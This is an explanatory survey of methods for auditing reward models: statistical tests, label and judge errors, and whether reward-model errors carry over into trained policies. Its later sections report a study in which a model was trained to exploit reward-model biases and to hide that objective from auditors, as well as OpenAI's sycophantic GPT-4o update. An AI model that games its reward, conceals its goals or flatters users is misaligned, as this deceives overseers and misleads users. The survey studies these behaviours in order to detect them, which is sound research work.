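Separate safety models prevent data about helpfulness from crowding out data about harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Labellers could call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including privacy. This rule also reduces the influence of severity judgements, because a privacy violation makes an answer unsafe even if the labeller considers it minor. This approach requires training and maintaining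 a second model, and rare harms can still get too little weight within that model.

Collecting new data is the only one of these remedies that adds examples, so it is the only one that helps when a category is missing entirely. With clear guidelines, it can also improve the labels. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although their assistants could program, and reweighting could not have supplied any. They suggest recruiting specialists and combining open-ended attacks with a list of known harms. In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues added a small number of prompts written to attack their latest model.

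Training only on a small set of new pairs can have side effects. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice, labelling the more polite answer as better. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3, and it now scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of test pairs, including 22% of the medical ones. Mixing the new pairs into the original data and retraining from scratch, as Pathmanathan and Huang did, takes more compute but is probably safer.

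## Whether an observed error pattern is real

Rare kinds of harm are harder to audit because most test sets contain few examples of them. If a reward model ranks 24 of 30 pairs about some harm correctly, its observed accuracy is 80%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 63% to 90%. The reward model may therefore have no problem with this harm, or it may be not much better than a coin toss. Even a perfect score would not rule out a problem, because a reward model with a true error rate of 9.5% would still get all 30 pairs right about one time in twenty.

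Published results have the same weakness. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's 40% figure for Skywork-8B on religious stereotypes comes from only 78 pairs, so its interval runs from about 30% to 51%. That range includes 50%, the result expected from a reward model with no leaning either way.

An auditor can calculate in advance how many pairs are needed to detect a difference in accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 80% of those in some category. If the auditor uses a test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, about 85 pairs from the category give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If accuracy in the category is 85%, the auditor needs about 315.

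### Testing many categories

Auditors usually test more than one category. Testing 40 categories at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average when no category has a real problem, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. The category with the highest observed error rate is also likely to look worse than it is, because picking the highest rate favors categories whose rates came out high by chance.

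The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each category then needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if none existed) of 0.00125 or less. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the auditor in the example above would need about 170 pairs from the category instead of 85.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which the k-th p-value is at most q · k / L, and reports the first k findings. Here L is the number of tests and q is the chosen limit. With 40 categories and a limit of 10%, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.03, and no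 later one meets its threshold, the auditor reports three findings. Uncorrected tests at the 5% level would have given at least five, and dividing that level by 40 would have left one. Both corrections must count every category the auditor looked at, including those left out of the write-up.

### Comparing patterns with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduce JANUS, a procedure for checking suspected error patterns before reporting them. They tested it on a language model answering questions, but it needs only a record of which examples the model got wrong, so an auditor could apply it to a reward model's rankings. It works as follows:

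1. Before looking at the errors, the auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties of the examples, such as whether the input is long.
2. The auditor divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. For each property, the auditor takes the error rate on discovery examples that have it and subtracts the error rate on those that do not.
4. The auditor shuffles the yes/no labels among the discovery examples, keeping the number of yeses the same, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this 100 or 200 times with randomly chosen properties gives a set of "decoys", whose differences are due to chance.
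5. The auditor picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
6. The auditor retests the properties that pass on the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if the difference has the same direction as before and is at least ten percentage points, and if both groups have enough examples.

The estimate in step 5 is

(L / K) · D / R

where L is the number of properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of properties and decoys whose differences reach the threshold. For example, if 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys reach it, chance alone would be expected to produce 0.4 of the 6. The estimated share of false findings is 6.7%, so the threshold is acceptable.

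In a test with a known error pattern, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables. It made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which involved long chains. On samples from two public benchmarks it confirmed none, although a program that searches for high-error groups had found one with a 93% error rate.

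The holdout check matters because results on the discovery set can be very misleading. In another version of the audit, questions with many names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest on the discovery set, but only 5 points lower on the holdout set. Wang and colleagues retest the candidates from their automated search on new prompts for the same reason.

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property really did raise the error rate. The table gives the chance that JANUS confirmed it:

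| Examples | Properties tested | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| 150 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| 115 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

An audit of this size that finds nothing is therefore very weak evidence of safety. If a reward model were 15 points worse on some kind of harm, JANUS would miss it at least nine times out of ten.

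The simulations gave each property to half of the examples, and rarer properties are harder still to detect. Repantis and colleagues provide an approximation for the holdout step alone. If a property raises the error rate from 10% to 25%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 160 holdout examples when half of them have the property, but about 1,090 when only 5% do. More data will not help detect a true difference below ten percentage points, because the procedure requires an observed difference of at least ten points.

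The decoys themselves have no clear advantage over standard tests. With the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six properties as JANUS. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of repetitions of the 41-property audit, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%.

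### Testing for lost confidence

An audit can get more information from each pair by using the reward model's scores as well as its ranking. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), Zang, Wei and colleagues use the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the better answer, which they call the model's confidence. A small change to a pair can lower this confidence from 95% to 60% while the ranking stays correct.

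There is independent evidence that measuring a reward model's confidence reveals damage that is hard to see in its rankings. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data with some of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.9 points but noticeably reduced the average score gap.

Zang and colleagues apply ten kinds of change. Five affect the prompt: added quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the answers: synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with greater length and formatting. For each pair i, they calculate

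d(i) = confidence before the change − confidence after it

If the change has no systematic effect, d(i) is as likely to be negative as positive. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times (B) and counts how often (c) the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The effect size is the average of d(i) divided by its standard deviation, which shows when a statistically significant drop is tiny. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg then corrects for the ten tests, with looser thresholds for tests in a group where real effects seem common.

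The researchers audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in chat, mathematics, code and safety. They conclude that 21 of the 26 are vulnerable on chat to both changed prompts and changed answers. Their detailed results suggest a different count: 22 have a significant drop for at least one change, and 15 have one for both groups. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 reward models and synonyms in 20, but added quotation marks did so in only two. Mathematics and code were much more robust, with translation causing a significant drop in five and four reward models respectively. (The researchers also report that larger drops went with worse trained policies under similar changes.)

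Results on safety prompts were also fragile, but the direction of the effect depended on the prompt. When the better answer complied with the request, adding a random username reduced the reward model FsfairX's confidence in that answer, with an effect size of 0.87. When the better answer refused, the username increased the model's confidence in it by a similar amount. The username seems to have pushed this reward model towards refusals. An auditor who tested only one of these categories would have called the shift a weakness or a strength, depending on the category.

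The method assumes that the changes don't affect the relative quality of the answers, which is doubtful. In the published example of a lengthened answer, the original correctly works out that if a month begins on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday. The longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday, so a reward model should score it lower. Translation is also questionable, because a weaker preference between two answers may be reasonable when the question is in English and both answers are in Chinese. The results also depend on the benchmark, since the same reward models generally showed larger and more frequent drops on chat pairs from the original *RewardBench* than on those from RM-Bench.

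### Errors in the labels

A real and repeatable error pattern can still come from the labels instead of the reward model. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by collecting the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones. Where the opposite pattern fitted the answers better, they flagged the label as suspect.

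GPT-5.4, using the judgments of several strong models, classified 81% of the 874 flagged items as mislabelled or as having no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. When strong models make the same mistake on a difficult item, the item can look mislabelled, so a flag justifies checking the label but does not prove it wrong.

The flagged labels make up 32% of RM-Bench's hard chat pairs but only 5 or 6% of its safety pairs. If all of these labels were wrong, a flawless reward model would score about 68% on the hard chat pairs and 95% on safety, which would look like a severe weakness in chat. Part of the problem is that the hard chat pairs set a short correct answer against a detailed one with errors added, and the detailed answer can still be more useful.

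In *RewardBench 2*, 21% of the labels for precise instructions are suspect. Label errors may therefore explain some, but not most, of the low accuracy (41.9%) of INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 in that domain. They may also contribute to the fragility that Zang and colleagues found on RM-Bench's chat pairs, since a model that becomes less confident in a wrong label has improved. They are less likely to explain the fragility on safety, where few labels are suspect.

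Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), and they agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Harm is also hard to label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Alipour and colleagues in which experienced content moderators disagreed substantially about the same material.

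### Errors made by a judge model

Using a language model as the judge adds another source of error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the chance that it accepts something correct, and its specificity q₀, the chance that it rejects something wrong. If the true accuracy is θ, the accuracy according to the judge is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

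A judge that is less accurate on one category can make a reward model appear less accurate there when it isn't. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly in each of two categories. In the first, the judge marks 95% of correct rankings as correct (its sensitivity) and 90% of incorrect rankings as incorrect (its specificity), so the measured accuracy is 86.5%. In the second, the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 70%, so the measured accuracy is 75%.

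*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from examples that people have also labelled, then solving for the true accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this correction gives 90% for both categories if the auditor measures the judge separately on each. Using the first category's figures for both would give 90% and 76.5%, a wider false gap than before the correction.

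Fiedler found a severe case of this when comparing language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates for the judge increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. Another method, which starts from human labels on each model's own answers, got the direction right but put Gemma's advantage at 14.9 points.

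### Clues about where a pair came from

A reward model may also do well on a category because the pairs resemble its training data in ways unrelated to quality. To study this, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two preference datasets. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare the model's confidence in the preferred answer with and without that pair in training.

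In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the model that wrote each answer was one of the strongest influences on the results. The reward models had learned that some models' answers usually win, and had memorised many of the exceptions. In the other dataset, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from users with less formal education. These users wrote about similar topics to the other users and were similarly proficient in English, but almost all of them came from a second round of recruitment.

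The study shows that reward models pick up traces of how a dataset was made, and that these traces can inflate accuracy on test pairs from the same source. It doesn't directly test whether a reward model can recognise which dataset a pair came from. A preference for answers that comply carried over to unseen pairs, but the reward models had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal. Good accuracy on refusals in familiar data may therefore not extend to new harmful requests. These are associations found mainly with a one-billion-parameter model, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

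Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on *RewardBench 2*, agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the benchmark's pairs in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Outsiders can't check because its training data is not public.

Because categories often come from different sources, these effects are easy to mistake for category errors. An auditor can guard against this by drawing each category from several sources and checking that the gap appears in all of them. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing on whole groups of users, or on answers from language models, that do not appear in the training data.

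### What a category finding should report

To support a finding, the report should give the number of pairs and errors inside and outside the category, with a confidence interval for the difference in error rates. It should also include the number of categories tested, when the auditor chose this one, and the result on new pairs. Average score gaps should appear alongside ranking accuracy because ranking accuracy does not detect leniency. If the auditor found nothing, the report should give the smallest difference the audit would probably have detected.

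An audit should describe its labels in similar detail, stating where the pairs came from, how often people agreed on them within the category, and, if a language model judge supplied the labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that category. When a judge performs poorly, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

An adequate report might state that a reward model misranked 72 of 400 new pairs about home addresses (18%, interval 15% to 22%), compared with 8% of other pairs. It would add that this category was the only one of 40 tested to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate, that the gap appeared in all three sources of pairs, and that two people labelling independently agreed on 93% of the pairs.

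## Whether reward model errors show up in the trained model

Even a well-supported finding about home addresses would describe only the reward model, not show that a policy trained on its scores supplies more addresses. The correlation in the 2024 red-team study can't settle this either, because none of the language models in the comparison had been trained with that reward model. Better evidence comes from two kinds of research. Some researchers test whether, across many reward models, those with higher benchmark scores give better results in use. Others plant or find a single error and look for its effects in a trained model.

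### Benchmark scores and best-of-N results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. An open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 completions for each prompt in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The tests covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual questions, instruction following and general chat. A reward model's average score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the average result of its picks. The benchmark's mathematics section was an especially good guide to results in mathematics and coding.

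This is strong evidence that errors on the benchmark matter for best-of-N sampling, at least on average. It provides little evidence about rare harms, because none of the seven tests measures safety.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses harm more directly. Its benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs of answers, mostly to real users' prompts, in 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios. GPT-4 scored the answers, and its choices agreed with human annotators on 78% of a sample of the harmlessness pairs. The leading reward models performed fairly evenly across the helpfulness scenarios but unevenly across the harmlessness ones, and all of them were generally weak on privacy and intellectual property. By contrast, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that their five reward models were most accurate on information hazards. One possible reason is that RMB also includes pairs of harmless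 answers in which one is better, and these are harder to rank than a refusal against a leak.

Zhou and colleagues then had reward models choose among five completions. They measured the results with several tests, including AdvBench, which checks whether a model resists harmful requests. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to give better results, while rankings on the original *RewardBench* predicted the results poorly. But an overall ranking can mislead a developer who cares mostly about harm. Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Part of this negative correlation is expected, since a reward model weak on both would not have reached the top ten. Zhou and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable for the purpose.

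In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on a different problem, how well an answer suits a particular user. Their benchmark's rank correlation with the results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. They describe the relationship as strong, but they compared only six reward models, using one policy with half a billion parameters. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 or stronger, positive or negative, would arise by chance about half the time.

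### Reinforcement learning and lineage

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, by reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Very low reward model scores on *RewardBench 2* somewhat predicted poor results, but above about 50, a higher score made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60 if they suited the policy in two other respects.

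The trained policy's results depended partly on whether it and the reward model had the same training lineage. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. Training the Tulu policy against a reward model built on Llama Instruct led to much worse results than using one from its own lineage, and some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models did not improve the policy. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap between lineages. Results also fell, though by less, when the reward model had learned only from a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

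The best-of-N results make it unlikely that a reward model from another lineage simply misjudges the policy's answers from the start. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote those completions too, and the benchmark still predicted which reward models would choose well among them. The problem therefore probably arises later, once training has changed the answers, or comes from how far apart the scores are, which doesn't affect best-of-N. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

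Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of reusing the reward model itself. Similarly, an audit of a public reward model is weaker evidence about a policy from another lineage, even if the audit is sound.

### Why the two methods can disagree

Best-of-N picks one answer from a fixed policy, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model simply scores longer answers higher. Best-of-16 will then pick the longest of 16 answers, which will average about 288 words. The average stays there because the policy hasn't changed. In reinforcement learning, long answers become typical, even longer ones then score above the new average, and the length keeps rising until the KL penalty or the end of training stops it.

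An error can also do more damage in best-of-N than in reinforcement learning. If a reward model scores a flattering answer 0.01 points above an honest one, best-of-N picks the flattering one whenever it chooses between the two. At β = 0.05, reinforcement learning's ideal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by only exp(0.01/0.05), or 1.22.

### Right rankings for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can also have the same accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which are language models that compare two answers in writing before naming the better one. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer contains a bulleted list. This choice still counts as correct when measuring ranking accuracy,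 but a policy trained on such judgements might learn to write lists instead of offering sympathy.

To measure this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. They compared two reward models on three benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
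| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, *RewardBench 2* | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The same policy, Qwen3-8B, was trained with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving on outside tests, but with RRM-32B its results collapsed, which a developer could not have predicted from the accuracy figures.

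Across seven reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.366 with the trained policy's average result. A stricter measure, which counts a pair as correct only if both the choice and the reasoning are right, correlated at 0.947. The stricter measure also had a much higher correlation on the other two benchmarks.

The contrast depends heavily on one run. All seven reward models scored between 72.9% and 76.3% on HelpSteer3, a range so narrow that one collapsed run can dominate the correlation. Without that run, the published figures for the other six give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide except for the collapsed run, where a warning would have been most valuable. The stricter measure also failed in one comparison. Training Qwen3-14B to choose correctly, without checking its reasons, lowered its strict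 score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with the retrained reward model did slightly better than the one trained with the original (59.4 against 59.1).

This check doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which returns a score without an explanation. The nearest equivalent is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes, as Wang and colleagues do to look for biases.

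Averages over prompts can also hide damage. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their answers to the same prompts at successive stages of training. In the most aggressive setting, which had no KL penalty, the reward rose while a Claude judge's rating fell in 37 of 256 comparisons. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed this pattern but the averages did not. These counts may be mostly noise. In the aggressive setting, both measures rose in 26 comparisons, both fell in 27, and the rating rose while the reward fell in 30. If the two measures moved independently, each of these four outcomes would occur about 30 times. Comparing prompts one at a time is still a sensible way to look for a rare error inherited from the reward model, but an auditor should sample several answers to each prompt so that chance differences average out.

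### A model that exploited errors it had only read about

Comparing many reward models can't show how a particular error reaches a policy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, so they knew every error in advance. For example, a reward model with these biases would favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and would penalise advice to see a doctor.

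The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, which reported that reward models have these biases. They then trained it on example answers that exploited 47 of the biases, after removing any examples in which the other five could have applied. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually favoured those 47 behaviours and was indifferent to the other five.

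The trained model exploited the five held-out biases much more often than before, although it had never been rewarded for them. It also sometimes acted on a previously unmentioned reward model bias when the researchers put a news article about it into the prompt, even though the question was about something else. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect. Without the artificial documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour. Two other ways of choosing the five held-out biases gave similar results.

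The formula for the ideal policy, in which a score raises the probability of the answer that earned it, doesn't describe this kind of inheritance. Training on 47 errors taught the model a more general habit of doing whatever reward models supposedly favour, and it learned about the other five errors from the documents. An auditor who tested the simulated reward model would have found the 47 errors but nothing wrong with its treatment of the other five.

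The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers wrote the documents for the experiment, stated the biases outright and rewarded dozens of them at once. Real training data also contain descriptions of reward model biases, including published audits, but these descriptions are scattered among far more text about other things. It is unknown whether they have a similar effect in ordinary training.

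The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it:

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | More than 70 |

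Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the artificial documents, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample they received. The fourth team noticed odd behaviour but identified less than 15% of the exploited biases. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly to do each odd thing.

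There were only four teams, and they differed in size, so their times are weak evidence about which tools work best. Errors that no document describes would also be harder to trace. But the fourth team's failure illustrates how hard it is to infer the reward from a policy. Without the training data or the reward model, an outside auditor may see the problem behavior and still be unable to establish its cause.

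In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from another company. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The model again exploited held-out biases, so the effect is not limited to one model or one training algorithm. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well. They did not run another contest between auditing teams.

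### Errors that cross categories

The held-out biases had little in common except the documents that described them. Puri and Prakash found that errors also spread more directly, within the reward model itself. In their work, 1,000 pairs with reversed labels in medicine or finance were enough to make a Llama-based reward model prefer harmful advice in seven other fields. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B did the same, preferring the harmful advice in 91.5% of all test pairs after the medical training and 95.7% after the financial training.

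A general benchmark would barely have revealed the change. After it, the Llama-based reward model scored about five points lower overall on *RewardBench 2*, but still higher than the unaltered Qwen-based one. A developer choosing between the two by score would have picked the one that had learned to prefer harmful advice.

The researchers' measurements suggest that the error spread so easily because fine-tuning had left little separation between sound and harmful advice. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. At the point where the Llama-based model computes its score, sound and harmful advice were originally 27.6 degrees apart. After the harmful training, they were only about 3.5 degrees apart. Training on a harmless preference for politeness brought them almost as close, so the narrowing came from fine-tuning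 on a narrow set of pairs, whatever their content. The reversed labels then needed only a small further shift to make the model score harmful advice above sound advice in every field at once.

The categories auditors use to organise a test need not correspond to separate parts of a reward model. A severe error in medical advice is therefore a reason to test legal and financial advice immediately, even if an earlier audit found them sound. Auditors also have reason not to count errors in several related categories as independent discoveries. But the categories were not interchangeable. After the medical training, the Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in all the home safety pairs but only 55% of the relationship pairs.

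Puri and Prakash deliberately made every label in the new data wrong, so natural errors may spread less. They also didn't train a policy against the altered reward models, so it is only an inference that doing so would produce a harmful policy. They did train the underlying language models directly on the same pairs. After direct preference optimization on the medical or financial pairs, Llama assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in about 67 to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. But when they asked models trained this way open-ended questions, a judge found no misaligned answers among 800, so a model can shift towards harmful answers in a comparison without writing them.

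Puri and Prakash cite work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) as a reason to think that policies could nevertheless inherit such an error. In that work, rewards from a language model grader made open-weight policies misaligned, but only after brief training on examples. This fits Shang and colleagues' argument that a mistaken reward can make an answer more common only if the policy already writes it sometimes.

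### Two cases at OpenAI

Planted errors leave open whether anything similar happens in commercial training. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which it did.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment, not the result of a controlled experiment.

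An audit of the primary reward signal would not have predicted the problem, since that signal was helping to prevent it. An audit of the new signal might have detected a preference for agreement, for example with the test in which Fein and colleagues add a user's wrong suggestion to a question. But the size of that preference would not have shown whether training favored flattery overall, which also depends on how the signals are weighted. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user-feedback signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. The honest answer leads by 0.4 points if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. To catch such an error, an auditor has to test the combined reward that the policy receives.

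OpenAI's other checks failed for reasons that also concern auditors. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. But if users tend to reward agreement, their approval in a trial is likely to have the same flaw as a reward signal built from their ratings.

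OpenAI had stronger evidence about the cause of ChatGPT's goblin habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. After the habit grew with GPT-5.4, the company compared the scores of answers with and without these words and traced the habit to the "Nerdy" reward.

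That comparison was itself a successful reward model audit, but OpenAI knew which words to test only because the policy was already overusing them. No auditor would have listed goblins as a category to test. An automated search might have proposed them if it had sampled answers written under the Nerdy instructions and enough of those answers had mentioned the creatures. Even then, the finding could have been dismissed. The fault was the repetition, which is visible only across many answers. The instructions asked for playful language, so a judge looking at one answer at a time might have favored the mention of a goblin, as the reward model did.

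OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI resorted to instructing it to avoid such language when working as a coding assistant. An auditor who finds an error after training has begun may therefore need to check the stored answers and the next model, as well as the reward.

### When a policy is likely to inherit an error

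The errors that clearly reached OpenAI's models concerned style and manner. A language model can flatter a user or add a metaphor in answer to almost any prompt, so it has constant opportunities to be wrongly rewarded for doing so. Few other parts of training would have discouraged mentions of goblins, and the training pressure against flattery had weakened. A policy is most likely to inherit an error when it already shows the behaviour fairly often, the combined reward favours the behaviour by a margin that is large compared with β, and training runs long enough for the effect to build up.

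Rare harms usually lack some of these conditions. The policy may seldom write the harmful answer, and other reward signals may favour declining. Suppose a reference policy supplies a private address 2% of the time when asked for one, and a reward model wrongly scores supplying it 1 point higher than declining. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy supplies the address 13% of the time. If a separate safety signal adds 1.5 points for declining, that rate falls to 0.7%, although the reward model's error is unchanged.

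The protection can fail in several ways. Some training instructions may make the harmful answer common, as the Nerdy instructions did with goblins. A developer may reduce the weight of the safety signal for an unrelated reason. The error may also be part of a wider fault, like the one in Puri and Prakash's reward models, and affect common requests that the auditor did not connect with it. Harm-aware accuracy accounts for the policy's typical scores, but it would not detect a later change in the signal weights.

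None of these studies trained a policy against a reward model with a known error on a rare harm and then measured that harm. Such an experiment would need two training runs with the same starting policy and prompts, but with the scores for harmful answers corrected in only one. If the policy trained on the uncorrected scores supplied more addresses, by a margin larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, the reward model's error would be the likely cause.

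## Whether an audit can confirm that an error has been repaired

A developer who finds an error in a reward model can retrain the model on corrected examples, give neglected data more weight, or adjust the scores directly. Even if the developer then repeats the audit and the error no longer appears in the test pairs, a policy trained on the new scores may exploit something else. Removing one bias from a reward model can push the policy towards another bias correlated with it, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

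Removing a reward model's bias towards long answers can push the policy towards sounding more certain. Many reward models score hedged answers lower, but hedges also make an answer longer, so a reward for length partly offsets the penalty for hedging. Once the developer removes the reward for length, only the penalty remains.

### Five outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues define the possible outcomes by comparing two ideal policies with the same reference policy and β. One maximises the original scores and the other the repaired scores. The outcome depends on how the average true reward differs between the policies, and on whether the average of any other unwanted feature differs. A feature is unwanted if it makes no difference to the true reward once the other features are fixed.

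| Average true reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A repair with side effects is easy to mistake for a fully successful one, because the answers do get better. Overcorrection can happen because the repair is too strong, or because the feature carried useful information. Long answers, for example, are sometimes better because they are more complete. A developer can investigate by applying the repair at partial strength, say 25%, 50% and 75%. If one of these gives better results than the original scores, the full repair was too strong. If none does, weakening the repair won't solve the problem.

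### Why the same audit can precede different outcomes

The repair that Lamparth and colleagues analyse most closely starts by approximating the reward model's scores on the audit answers as a weighted sum of features. It then subtracts the term for the unwanted feature:

repaired score = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

Here φ is the feature, such as length, and g is its weight in the approximation. On the audit answers, the repaired scores have a weight of zero on length and the same weights as before on everything else. An auditor who checks the same answers for length bias will therefore always find that the repair worked.

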